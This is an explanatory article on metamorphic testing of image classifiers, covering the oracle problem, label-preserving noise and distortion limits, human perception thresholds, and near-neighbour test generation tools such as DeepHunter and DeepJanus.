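# Choosing metamorphic transformations for image classifiers: output-preserving noise and near-neighbour changes

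## Testing a classifier by comparing pairs of images

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or document types like "invoice" and "letter". Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, and their developers then check them on other examples whose labels they know. Metamorphic testing is another way to check a classifier, and it can find mistakes without the tester knowing what the images show. The tester alters an image, runs the classifier on both versions and compares the two predictions. If the alteration should not change the label but the predictions differ, the classifier has made a mistake.

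Whether a changed prediction is a mistake therefore depends on the alteration. Light scanner noise leaves a handwritten 3 a 3, so a changed prediction is a mistake. Closing the two gaps on the left side of the 3 makes it look more like an 8, and at some point people start to read it as one, so a changed prediction may be right.

### The oracle problem

Anyone who tests a program needs a way to decide whether its output is correct, which software engineers call a test oracle. Often the oracle is just a stored value that the output has to match, but sometimes nobody has such a value. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of complicated numerical simulations and code generated by a compiler, where working out the right output by other means is difficult and error-prone. This is called the oracle problem. A more recent survey, *Metamorphic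 Relation Generation* (2024), points out that the problem undermines testing in general, because a tester who cannot verify a result cannot judge whether the program passed.

The oracle problem is milder for images. A person can label a clear digit in about a second, so an oracle exists, but it can label only one image at a time. There are 256^784 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, a number with 1,889 digits. Nearly all of them are meaningless static, but the recognisable digits are still far too many for anyone to label. Testing on a labelled set doesn't show how the classifier would handle slightly fainter, thicker or dirtier versions of the same digits.

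One alternative is to write the program twice and compare the results, which testers call a pseudo-oracle. In his Columbia University thesis proposal, *Using Metamorphic Testing at Runtime to Detect Defects in Applications*, Murphy (2008) notes that a second implementation may not exist, and if it does, its developers may be prone to the same mistakes. Metamorphic testing needs only one implementation, which it runs twice.

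### From a sine to a digit

The standard example in the literature is the sine function. Suppose a program returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people could tell whether that is correct. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the tester can run the program on π − 12 and compare the two outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program is faulty.

For example, suppose a program computes the sine from the first four terms of its Taylor series, x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7!, which is accurate near zero and less accurate further away. For x = 3 it returns 0.0911, which looks plausible because every sine lies between −1 and 1. For π − 3 it returns 0.1411. Since sin(π − x) = sin x, the two values should be equal. At least one is therefore wrong, and the tester can tell this without looking up either. But the tester has to know the relation beforehand, because it can't be read off the formula.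 Murphy and Kaiser use the same series in *Metamorphic Runtime Checking of Non-Testable Programs* to show how an implementation can obscure a property of the function it computes.

Now let the program be a digit classifier f, and let the input be a scanned 3. This is the source image, x. A transformation T adds faint speckle to it and so produces the follow-up image, T(x). The classifier makes two predictions, f(x) and f(T(x)), and the tester checks one relation between them:

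f(T(x)) = f(x).

A metamorphic relation is a statement of how the prediction on the follow-up image should relate to the prediction on the source image. A pair whose predictions do not satisfy the relation is a violation, for example when the classifier labels the clean image 3 and the speckled one 5.

Once the tester has written T and the relation, a machine can pick a source image, transform it, run the classifier on both images, compare the two outputs, and repeat until it finds a violation or runs out of time. Any unlabelled scans can serve as source images.

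A metamorphic relation such as f(T(x)) = f(x) can be checked only by comparing two runs, whereas an assertion in a program's code, such as "the output is one of the ten digits", has to hold in each single run. The relation doesn't have to be an equality. Segura and colleagues describe a test of a web search engine in which adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results. Their search for "metamorphic" gave about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" gave 8,380, so the relation held.

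### Output-preserving noise and near-neighbour changes

The classifier is a function f, and the correct label is a function h, where h(x) is the label that a competent human following the task's labelling rules would give to image x. A machine can compute f(x) quickly for any image, but finding h(x) requires a person to label x, and most images have never been labelled.

Output-preserving noise is a distortion T, within stated limits of strength, such that

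h(T(x)) = h(x) for every source image x in a stated domain D.

Label preservation means that the source image x and the follow-up image T(x) have the same correct label, h(x) = h(T(x)). If the classifier f is right about both images, then f(T(x)) = h(T(x)) = h(x) = f(x). So if its two predictions differ, it must be wrong about at least one of the images.

Whether a transformation preserves the correct output depends on the domain D. A blur of a given width leaves a large, open 3 readable but fills in the gaps of a small, cramped one. Relations for ordinary software can also depend on the domain. Murphy and Kaiser discuss a simulation of a hospital emergency room in which adding doctors should change nothing, provided there are already so many that no patient waits. With too few doctors, the property fails even if the simulator is correct. Testers therefore attach a precondition to the relation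 to restrict the source cases they apply it to. For images, the precondition might be a minimum stroke spacing or a minimum height in pixels.

A near-neighbour change yields a similar image whose correct label may or may not be the same. The tester cannot state a domain on which the label is sure to survive. All that remains is

P[h(T(x)) = h(x)] = p, where p lies somewhere between 0 and 1 and nobody knows its value.

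The probability is over the source images and any random settings the transformation T uses. An individual follow-up image is not random. Competent people would read it as a 3, read it as an 8, or disagree, but nobody has asked them. The tester may still expect equal predictions as a rule of thumb, because a small change to an image usually preserves its label.

Without a guarantee that the correct label stays the same, the test can report faults that don't exist. Suppose that p, the probability that the label is preserved, is 0.9 and that the classifier is perfect. Out of 1,000 pairs, about 100 will show a violation, and every one will be a false alarm, meaning that the correct label changed and the classifier made no error. The test can also miss real faults. If the 3 has really become an 8 and the classifier still answers 3, the two outputs are equal, so the test doesn't detect the fault,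 which is called excessive invariance.

In a third case, the transformation changes the correct label in a known way, and the tester requires the classifier to output the new label. For example, a 6 rotated by 180 degrees should be classified as a 9.

In the software-testing literature, a metamorphic relation must express a necessary property of the program, one that every correct version would satisfy. Segura and colleagues therefore treat a violation as a sign of a bug. The equality between the two predictions meets this definition for output-preserving noise, so a violation shows that at least one prediction is wrong. It does not meet the definition for a near-neighbour change, because a perfect classifier would violate it whenever the label really changed. It is still convenient to call this expectation a metamorphic relation because it has the same form. However, a violation is much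 weaker evidence of an error and only gives someone a reason to look at the image.

Strictly, the only difference is in h, which depends on people. No theorem guarantees that people will still read a 3 as a 3 after speckle of a certain density is added. Testers who call a distortion output-preserving are making an empirical claim about how humans read images, and if that claim is false for some source images, the test will again produce false alarms.

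### What a passed test leaves open

Adding output-preserving noise to a source image of a 3 produces a second image whose correct label is also 3. The classifier's predictions for the two images can combine in five ways.

| Prediction on source image | Prediction on follow-up image | Result | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | pass | none |
| 3 | 8 | violation | follow-up |
| 8 | 3 | violation | source |
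| 8 | 5 | violation | both |
| 8 | 8 | pass | both |

In the bottom row, the classifier misread both the original 3 and its noisy version as an 8, so it passed. Murphy notes that such tests can reveal defects but can never show that there are none, because two outputs can agree and both be wrong. The sine relation has the same limitation, since a program that returned 2 sin(x) for every x would satisfy it. Even a classifier that labels every image a 3 would pass every test that requires equal predictions, though it would be right only 10% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of the ten digits.

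In the third row, the noise happened to correct a mistake. The result still counts as a violation because the tester can't tell from the two predictions alone which one is wrong, or whether both are. *Metamorphic Runtime Checking of Applications without Test Oracles* (Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues, 2014) states only that a violation means one or both of the outputs are incorrect.

Metamorphic testing cannot replace a measurement of accuracy. Accuracy is the share of images for which f(x) = h(x), and computing it requires a label for every image. A metamorphic test measures the share of pairs for which f(T(x)) = f(x), which requires no labels. A classifier can do well on one measure and badly on the other. One that gives every image the same label is perfectly consistent but useless, while one with excellent accuracy on clean scans may perform badly when the scanner glass is dirty.

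Training-data augmentation uses many of the same transformations to train a classifier, whereas metamorphic testing checks the classifier without changing it. In augmentation, the developer adds altered copies of the training images and keeps their original labels. If a transformation does not preserve the label, a tester gets false alarms, and a developer trains the classifier on wrong labels, such as a 3 for an image that now shows an 8.

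### From numerical programs to machine learning

Checks of this kind predate the term "metamorphic testing". Segura and colleagues cite earlier work that tested numerical programs by splitting an input into two random parts and checking whether P(x) = P(x₁) + P(x₂), and work on fault tolerance that recomputed a result from a rewritten form of the same input. Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced metamorphic testing in a 1998 technical report as a way to generate new test cases from existing ones, including those that had revealed no failure and that a tester would otherwise set aside. They also went beyond identities to include inequalities and other relations.

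At the end of 2008, Murphy wrote that he knew of no work besides his own group's that applied software-testing techniques to machine learning programs. Earlier that year, the group had set out six classes of properties in *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (2008). Murphy and Kaiser later illustrated the classes with a function that sums a list of n numbers. The table below gives their results for the sum, and its last column shows what the same operation would do to the pixel values of a digit image.

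| Class | Change to the input | Effect on the sum | Same operation on a digit image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | add a constant c to every number | rises by nc | brighter image, same digit until pixels saturate |
| Multiplicative | multiply every number by c | multiplied by c | changed contrast, same digit within limits |
| Permutative | shuffle the order | unchanged | scrambled pixels, no digit left |
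| Invertive | reverse the order | unchanged | half-turn, so a 6 becomes a 9 |
| Inclusive | add a number t | rises by t | with a blank margin as the addition, same digit |
| Exclusive | remove a number t | falls by t | cropping, same digit until a stroke is lost |

The two right-hand columns rarely agree. Shuffling leaves a sum unchanged but makes an image unrecognisable, so the follow-up image is not a valid input for the task. A tester therefore cannot reuse one kind of program's list of safe transformations for another. The classes do not guarantee safety either, since Murphy and Kaiser say explicitly that the output may change under any of them, as long as the change is predictable. Murphy and colleagues later defined this precisely with two functions, t, which changes the input, and g, which makes the corresponding change to the output. A program f has the property if f(t(x)) equals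 g(f(x)) for every input x. For output-preserving noise, g leaves the output unchanged, while in the example of the 6 and the 9, it replaces one label with the other.

Much of this early work altered the data from which a program learned. In one experiment, the Columbia group shuffled the order of the input data for SVM-Light, a widely used learning program, and got different results, although in theory the order should not have mattered. Another of their examples, closer to image testing, is a detector of network attacks that has learned how often each byte value occurs in normal traffic. Shuffling the bytes of an incoming message should not change the detector's output, because its model uses only byte frequencies.

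The detector's guarantee comes from the way the program works. An image classifier usually has no such guarantee, because no step in building a neural network makes its answer independent of scanner noise. The requirement that the answer should not change comes entirely from the task, that is, from h. A violation can therefore show that a prediction is wrong even when the code contains no programming error. The cause may be a training set in which every scan was clean.

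The six classes also don't settle how to transform images, because none covers random noise or an expectation that only tends to hold. Murphy considered the list incomplete and planned to add more complex categories. Scans of characters normally include dirt and blur, so noise is the natural transformation to try first.

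## Noise and distortions that should leave the label unchanged

Two scans of the same page always differ a little. The sensor adds grain, dust settles on the glass, the paper lies at a slightly different angle and the software compresses the file. Output-preserving noise imitates these differences. A tester has to choose both an operation and a limit on its strength, because any distortion will make a 3 unreadable if it is strong enough.

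### Exact and perceptual relations

A few transformations preserve the label because they leave every pixel unchanged, so no one has to judge whether the image still looks the same. If a tester saves a greyscale scan as a lossless PNG file and loads it again, the classifier receives the same array of numbers. Then T(x) = x, and any deterministic classifier, however bad, must give the same prediction. The test therefore shows almost nothing about what the classifier has learned, and a violation points to the software around it. With colour images, for example, the loading code might read the channels of the two formats in a different order, or someone might have left a random component switched on.

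Testers can also build exact relations from operations that undo each other, such as inverting the brightness twice. They have to check that the operations preserve the pixels, though. Converting a JPEG file to PNG keeps the decoded pixels, but the reverse conversion does not. Some exact relations require retraining because they compare classifiers trained on rearranged data.

All the other relations discussed here are perceptual, meaning that the pixel values change and the relation holds only because people still see the same thing. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, a 2020 workshop paper by Hu, Salay and colleagues, divides such changes into those people cannot see and visible ones that keep the structure of the image. A change nobody can see cannot alter the label a person would give, so the tester only has to show that it is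 invisible. Each kind of visible change needs its own argument that the label stays the same.

### The main operations

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by applying 15 kinds of distortion, at five strengths each, to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The strengths given here come from an adaptation of their code in the Python package yamle and apply to images at least 65 pixels across unless stated otherwise. In the formulas, xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, from 0 for black to 1 for white.

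Additive Gaussian noise shifts every pixel by its own random amount:

x′ᵢ = clip(xᵢ + σzᵢ, 0, 1).

Each zᵢ is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, σ sets the strength of the noise, and clip replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The result looks like the grain in a picture taken in poor light. The five strengths run from σ = 0.08 to σ = 0.38. Clipping also reduces contrast. On a white digit with a black background, clipped noise can only brighten the background and darken the strokes, each by about 0.4σ on average. At σ = 0.38, the average difference between strokes and background falls from 1 to about 0.7.

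People can read a noisy digit because the eye in effect averages neighbouring pixels. The average of n pixels has noise of σ/√n, so long strokes stay visible at noise levels that hide small features. The opening on the left side of a 3 may cover only four pixels, so its average brightness has noise of σ/2. If the stroke is only 0.2 brighter than the background, at σ = 0.38 that noise is 0.19, about as large as the difference in brightness between an open gap and a closed one.

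Shot noise occurs because light arrives in discrete units. The code draws a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean cxᵢ and divides it by c, which gives a standard deviation of √(xᵢ/c). Black pixels stay black, and white pixels get the most noise. The same setting therefore speckles the background when the digit is black on white, but the strokes when it is white on black.

Salt-and-pepper noise replaces a share p of the pixels, half of them with black and half with white. Hendrycks and Dietterich use a colour version, which they attribute to bit errors; on a scan it looks like fine dust. Their strengths range from p = 0.03 to p = 0.27. For images up to 32 pixels across, the strongest setting is p = 0.07, which replaces about 55 of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 digit. The digit stays readable as long as the specks are smaller than the details that identify it. A one-pixel opening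 closes if that pixel turns white, which happens in 3.5% of images at p = 0.07. An opening that closes only if two particular pixels turn white does so in about 0.1% of images.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, with weights proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²) at distance d. It imitates a slightly unfocused lens, and related averages imitate a moving camera. The strengths run from σ = 1 to σ = 6 pixels. Blur erases details needed to identify the image's class when its width approaches that of the narrowest gap. If a black gap two pixels wide lies between two broad white strokes, the brightness at its centre rises from 0 to 0.32 at σ = 1, 0.62 at σ = 2 and 0.87 at σ = 6, when the two strokes look like one.

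JPEG compression cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the weight F of each pattern to a multiple of a step size q:

F′ = q · round(F/q).

Compressing a test image as a JPEG imitates what phones and document systems do when they store a file. JPEG divides the image into blocks, describes each block as a weighted sum of patterns, and rounds each weight to a multiple of a step size. Weights smaller than half a step become zero, and a lower quality setting makes the steps larger. Fine patterns usually get the largest steps, so thin strokes and narrow gaps degrade first. A digit 200 pixels high covers hundreds of blocks and usually stays readable at a low setting, but a digit eight pixels high may fit into a single block and have only a few weights left after rounding.

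Changes of brightness and contrast imitate different lighting, exposure or faded print:

x′ᵢ = clip(xᵢ + b, 0, 1) and x′ᵢ = clip(m + c(xᵢ − m), 0, 1),

where m is the mean brightness of the image. The code uses b from 0.1 to 0.5 and c from 0.4 down to 0.05. Brightening keeps every difference between pixels until clipping begins. For a pencil digit with brightness 0.8 on white paper, clipping begins at once, and at b = 0.2 the page is blank. Lower contrast shrinks all the differences in proportion. That does no harm until the file format has too few brightness levels left to store them. At c = 0.05 the full distance from black to white covers about 13 of the usual 256 levels, and the pencil digit differs from its paper by two or three.

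Small rotations and shifts imitate a crooked page or an off-centre crop. If the program rotates the image by an angle θ about its centre m and then shifts it by t, the new pixel at position u takes its value from the old position

R₋θ(u − m − t) + m,

where R₋θ is a rotation by −θ. This position usually falls between pixels, so the program has to interpolate, which adds a slight blur. A shift by whole pixels adds none. Shifts lose evidence when part of a stroke leaves the frame, but with some characters the position itself is evidence, as when a comma moves up and becomes an apostrophe. Rotation has a similar limit. A plus sign turned by 45 degrees is a multiplication sign, and at about half that angle it could be either.

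### Finding the limit by looking

A distortion level used in a benchmark may be too strong for a metamorphic test. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer the internal representations of image models, leaves out the fifth level of ImageNet-C because the distortion often hides the object. Some unreadable images are tolerable when the goal is only to rank classifiers, since all of them are tested on the same images, but in a metamorphic test an unreadable follow-up image is likely to produce a false alarm.

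The easiest way to set a limit is to look at some images. Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021) did this in *Models of Computational Profiles*, where they needed altered images that kept their labels to study the activity inside a neural network. They set limits for shifts, scaling and rotation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of clothing. For each transformation, they started with a deliberately wide range, applied random values from it to a subset of the images, and looked for results that had lost their meaning or differed greatly from the original. They then narrowed the range and repeated the process until they accepted both the lower and upper bounds. For digits, a tester might start with rotations of up to 90 degrees either way, find sevens lying on their sides, and try 40 degrees next.

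Inspecting the images takes an afternoon and needs no special equipment, but the inspectors know what the originals showed. Someone who has just seen a 3 will still see a 3 in a smudge that a fresh reader would call an 8. It's better to show people the altered images without the originals and ask for a label.

The sample also has to be large enough. If a tester inspects 100 altered images and finds nothing wrong, the true share of spoiled images could still be about 3%, at 95% confidence. In a run of 10,000 pairs, about 300 follow-up images would then lack a reliable label. The risk grows when a program searches for failures. Merlo and colleagues rotated their 60,000 training images repeatedly until the network's prediction went from correct to incorrect. Such a search tends to push images towards the ends of the permitted range, where the inspectors were least sure.

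### Finding the limit by measuring people

In the 2020 workshop paper, Hu and colleagues proposed searching for the limit automatically with an image-quality metric, a formula that predicts how a change will look to a person. They used the visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR), which estimates whether a difference between two images is visible. For one street photograph, the search gave a range of 0 to 0.067 for the variance of invisible Gaussian noise. When they added noise with a variance of only 0.001, the object detector YOLO v4 mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the original.

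The upper end of that range looks too high. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, a variance of 0.067 is a standard deviation of about 0.26, which is the fourth of the five noise strengths in ImageNet-C. Most people would notice that much grain. YOLO's failure does not depend on the upper end, since a variance of 0.001 is a standard deviation of only about 0.03, less than half the weakest ImageNet-C strength.

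Most testers don't need the distortion to be invisible, because people can recognise many visibly damaged images. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) found that people classified blurred and noisy images more accurately than the neural networks of the time. Hu, Salay and colleagues therefore measured how much visible damage people can tolerate in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022).

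They first needed a common scale, because the same setting has different effects on different images. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while brightening a pale one washes the car out. Their scale uses visual information fidelity (VIF), a metric that estimates how much of the information a viewer could extract from the original is still available in the altered image. The visual change Δv is

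Δv = 0 if the change is invisible according to VSNR, or if VIF > 1,

Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise.

A VIF above 1 means that the alteration improved the image. Δv therefore ranges from 0 (no loss) to 1 (loss of all visual information).

About 2,000 people then took part through Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing in the brain, and had to say whether the image showed a car. The experiment covered eight transformations of ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each. Five people judged every image, giving 80,000 answers. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, so no one judged an altered image already knowing the original. Hu and colleagues ran a second experiment with four of the transformations on CIFAR-10, a set of very small colour images.

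To find the thresholds, they sorted the pairs by Δv, smoothed the results and used a statistical test to find where human performance dropped significantly. They did this separately for accuracy and for consistency, which is how often people gave the altered image the same label as the original. The table gives some of the results.

| Transformation | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, consistency | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, consistency |
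|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | not tested | not tested |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the running text of the paper has 0.8 and 0.86 instead.)

Each threshold sets a requirement for the classifier. Correctness preservation requires accuracy on images altered up to the accuracy threshold to be at least as high as on the originals, so checking it requires labels. Prediction preservation requires the classifier to keep its original prediction on images altered up to the consistency threshold at least as often as it does on barely changed images, and can be checked without labels. This applies the metamorphic relation f(T(x)) = f(x) to the rate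 of unchanged predictions rather than to each image, so a single changed prediction does not violate the requirement.

The thresholds are also based on average human performance, and mark the point at which a fall in that average becomes large enough to detect with 1,000 pairs. A smaller experiment would tend to detect the fall later and give a more generous limit. A threshold doesn't guarantee that every image below it keeps its label, because an individual photograph may have become unreadable. Someone still has to look at a violation before calling it a fault.

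Hu and colleagues tested 13 trained classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The requirements allowed no loss of accuracy, so a classifier could fail after only a small drop. Under Gaussian noise, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell by an estimated 0.0045, or fewer than five images in a thousand. It failed because the uncertainty of the estimate allowed a fall of up to about 0.015. Some drops were much larger, such as the eight percentage points that one CIFAR-10 network lost when the contrast changed.

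Another CIFAR-10 network came second for accuracy on JPEG images but last for keeping its predictions. Hu and colleagues present this as a weakness that an accuracy test would miss, but their figures are not quite consistent. With only two possible answers, car or not car, a prediction can change only if the network is wrong on either the original or the altered image. The reported error rates are 0.6% on the originals and 3.4% on the altered images, so at most about 4% of predictions could change, yet the reported share is over 6%. Perhaps the comparison of predictions used finer labels, or the table contains an error.

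The task was also very easy. People can apparently tell a car from other things when defocus has removed 98% of the visual information, but we shouldn't expect them to tell a 3 from an 8 through the same blur. A follow-up by the same group, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), suggests that a harder task lowers the limit. In that study, 7,718 people sorted images into 16 categories under 14 distortions. Their performance fell slowly at first, then much faster past a turning point. For Gaussian and uniform noise, the fast decline began at around Δv = 0.8, compared with the earlier threshold of 0.91 for recognising cars. The two studies defined their limits differently, so this comparison is rough.

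Shen and colleagues also found that four types of noise affected people in much the same way, as did five types of blur, so a tester could measure human performance for one type in each group and reuse the result for the others. But most classifiers came closer to human performance under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise, so a test suite still needs more than one type of noise, even if a single human experiment covers them all.

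Neither study gives limits for rotations and shifts. VIF compares the two images position by position, and Shen and colleagues restrict their measure to pixel-level changes. For geometric changes, testers still have to inspect images or ask people directly.

### Why one limit does not suit every image

Images differ in contrast, size and quality, and each of these affects how much distortion an image can take before its label no longer applies. A single limit, such as σ ≤ 0.1, will therefore not suit every source image.

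A single limit on brightening or noise doesn't suit every image, because the contrast between stroke and background varies. On white paper, brightening by b = 0.2 leaves a digit in black ink clear but erases a pencil digit with brightness 0.8. Similarly, noise with σ = 0.1 is a tenth of the difference in brightness between the black ink and the paper, but half the difference between the pencil and the paper.

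The transformation strengths in yamle vary with image width. The table gives the weakest and strongest settings.

| Operation | Up to 32 pixels | 64 pixels | 65 pixels or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.38 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, p | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Gaussian blur, σ in pixels | 0.4 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 to 6 |
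| JPEG quality | 80 to 40 | 65 to 25 | 25 to 7 |

A blur of one pixel is the strongest setting for the smallest images and the weakest for the largest. JPEG quality 25 is the harshest setting for images 64 pixels wide and the mildest for images 65 pixels wide. Even these separate scales can mislead, because they ignore the size of the character. A page scanned at 2,000 pixels across counts as a large image, but its digits may be only 12 pixels high, and a blur of six pixels would destroy them. It makes more sense to express the limit as a fraction of the stroke width or of the narrowest gap.

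The source image's quality matters because existing blur may already have used up most of the tolerance. Two successive Gaussian blurs of strengths σ₁ and σ₂ are equivalent to a single blur of strength √(σ₁² + σ₂²). If the scanner has already blurred a digit by one pixel, a test blur of one pixel brings the total to about 1.4. A gap that remains visible up to a blur of 1.2 would survive the test on a sharp scan but disappear on this one. Measuring Δv does not solve this problem because it compares the altered image with the source without accounting for the source's quality.

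The human thresholds depend on the kind of image. For JPEG compression, people tolerated a visual change of 0.94 on ImageNet photographs but only 0.60 on CIFAR-10 images, which already look blurred. Hu and colleagues checked that their ImageNet thresholds hold for other samples of the same kind of photograph, but they warn against applying them to a different kind.

### Why safe distortions can be unsafe together

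Real scans are noisy, blurred and crooked at the same time, and models of document degradation combine such effects. But two distortions that are each safe alone may not be safe in sequence, because the first can move an image outside the domain where the second preserves its label. Suppose T₁ preserves the label for every image in a domain D₁, and T₂ does so for every image in D₂. Applying T₁ and then T₂ to an image x in D₁ is guaranteed to preserve the label only if T₁(x) lies in D₂.

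A white 3 on a black background is still easy to read when its contrast is reduced to c = 0.2, which leaves the strokes 0.2 brighter than the background, or 51 brightness levels. Adding noise of σ = 0.2 to the original 3 is also harmless. But adding the same noise after reducing the contrast can make an opening in the 3 look filled in. Averaged over the four pixels of an opening, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A viewer who judges whether the opening is closer in brightness to the strokes or to the background will be wrong whenever the average noise brightens it by more than 0.1. Ignoring clipping, this happens about 16% of the time. On the original 3, the average noise would have to exceed 0.5, or five standard deviations, which almost never happens.

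The order of the distortions also matters. If the tester adds the noise before reducing the contrast, the reduction weakens the noise along with the digit, and the 3 remains about as readable as it was with the noise alone. Limits for combined distortions therefore have to specify the order.

Sometimes a test image has a second distortion that goes unnoticed. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that they saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Rotating an image with interpolation also adds some blur.

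Tools that apply many alterations in a row need a rule to stop the damage from building up. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes one that repeatedly alters images to find inputs that make a neural network fail. It allows only one geometric change (a shift, scaling, shearing or rotation) in each sequence, on the grounds that several are more likely to produce a meaningless image. Changes to pixel values may recur, but each new image must pass a check. If fewer than a share α of the pixels have changed, they may change by any amount. Otherwise, every pixel must change by less than β × 255 levels.

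The tool makes this comparison with a fixed reference image, either the original or, after a geometric change, the image just after that change. Comparing each image only with the one before it would let ten changes of 20 levels add up to 200. The more cautious *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) mainly avoids geometric changes, because they may make images unrecognisable, and constrains images that the program alters several times.

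Such a rule limits how much an image changes but not where. With α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, for example, up to 15 pixels in a digit of 28 by 28 pixels may change by any amount. If each of the two openings in a 3 is two pixels wide and three high, filling both takes 12 pixels, so an 8 would pass as a harmless variant of a 3. The other half of the rule can also fail, because it permits changes of up to 50 levels across the whole image, which is enough to erase a pencil stroke that differs from the paper by 40.

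The human thresholds don't cover combinations either, since Hu and colleagues tested each transformation separately. Eight transformations make 56 ordered pairs. At 5,000 answers about altered images per pair, measuring them all would take 280,000 answers, even without varying the relative strengths. A tester therefore has to inspect the final images after the whole sequence, or screen them with a program, and reduce the individual strengths until people can read the result.

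## Near-neighbour changes whose correct label is uncertain

A near-neighbour change moves an image towards another class, for example by closing the gap in a C until it starts to look like an O. Testers can edit a meaningful feature such as a stroke, mix two images, move a short distance in the latent space of a generative model, or pair an image with its nearest neighbour in a dataset. None of these methods guarantees that the correct label stays the same, and testers can't tell whether it does from the size of the change alone.

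### Why pixel distance does not settle the label

The usual measure of the difference between two images is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. Take an image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 changes each of the 784 pixels by an average squared amount of 0.01, so before clipping its typical size is

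0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

Suppose the image shows a white C on black, with a gap of six pixels on its right side. Filling the gap changes six pixels from 0 to 1, a change of size √6, or about 2.45. This change can turn the C into an O, even though it is smaller than the noise, which leaves the C readable.

A harmless shift can produce a larger distance than either. If a vertical stroke 20 pixels high with sharp edges moves one pixel sideways, 20 pixels turn black and 20 turn white, which gives a distance of √40, or about 6.3.

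A limit on how much any single pixel can change would separate the noise from the filled gap here. But it would miss a filled gap in a faint C, just as DeepHunter's rule can miss an erased pencil stroke.

The direction of the change matters because closing the gap requires the same six pixels to brighten together. Noise moves the image in that direction by a random amount with a standard deviation of only 0.1, and nearly all of its 2.8 of movement is in other directions. Moving halfway from the C to the O takes 1.22, or about 12 standard deviations. A tester could add this noise to the C billions of times without half closing the gap.

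A classifier may change its prediction much closer to the original image than people would change their label. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports many directions around a test image in which the prediction changes at only slightly more than the minimum distance. But those directions were found by a search that used the classifier, so random noise would not necessarily find them. People may also see no change of label at those points.

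### Editing a stroke

To edit a character, a program needs a description of its strokes. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, presented DeepJanus, a tool that looks for small edits to a digit that change a neural network's behaviour. They applied it to MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits.

A program called Potrace first reduces the digit to pure black and white, removes specks and traces the edges of the strokes with Bézier curves. A cubic Bézier curve runs from a start point P₀ to an end point P₃, and two control points, P₁ and P₂, bend it:

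B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²tP₁ + 3(1 − t)t²P₂ + t³P₃, for t from 0 to 1.

DeepJanus moves one of these points by a small random amount and draws the result as a new greyscale image. Moving P₁ by a distance δ moves the curve by at most 4δ/9, so the stroke bends slightly and stays smooth.

A tester can use the same representation to make a near neighbour deliberately. The tester traces the source image, chooses a feature that separates two classes, such as the opening of a 3, moves the points beside it, and redraws the image. This requires only the source image and a way to describe characters as strokes. When this fails, the result is usually invalid because the points have moved so far that the strokes no longer form any character.

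Tracing also changes the image before any edit, because Potrace discards grey levels and specks. It's therefore better to trace and redraw the source image too, so that the two images differ only in the edit.

### How DeepJanus finds pairs

DeepJanus looks for pairs of similar images, made from the same digit, where the classifier gets one right and the other wrong. Riccio and Tonella call the set of such pairs the frontier of behaviours. A prediction counts as right if it matches the original digit's label, because the program can't check whether people would still give the changed image that label.

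The search starts with two copies of a digit that the classifier recognises, and alters one of them. Each image's score is the classifier's confidence in the original digit minus its highest confidence in any other digit. If the original digit is a 5, and the classifier gives 0.95 to 5 and at most 0.03 to any other digit, the score is 0.92. The score turns negative when the prediction changes.

The search tries to reduce the product of a pair's two scores. Scores of 0.92 and 0.25 give a product of 0.23. If further editing lowers the second score to −0.05, the product is negative and the pair lies on the frontier. If both predictions are wrong, the product is positive, so the pair doesn't count.

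A search with only this goal could return the same kind of pair over and over. DeepJanus therefore also tries to maximise

(distance to the nearest stored pair) − k × (distance between the two images),

with k = 0.1 for digits. The first term spreads the results out, and the second keeps the two images of each pair alike. A new frontier pair enters the store if it lies more than 4 units from every pair already there. Otherwise it competes with its nearest neighbour, and the pair whose images are more alike stays. For digits, the search worked on 100 pairs at a time and ran for 4,000 rounds.

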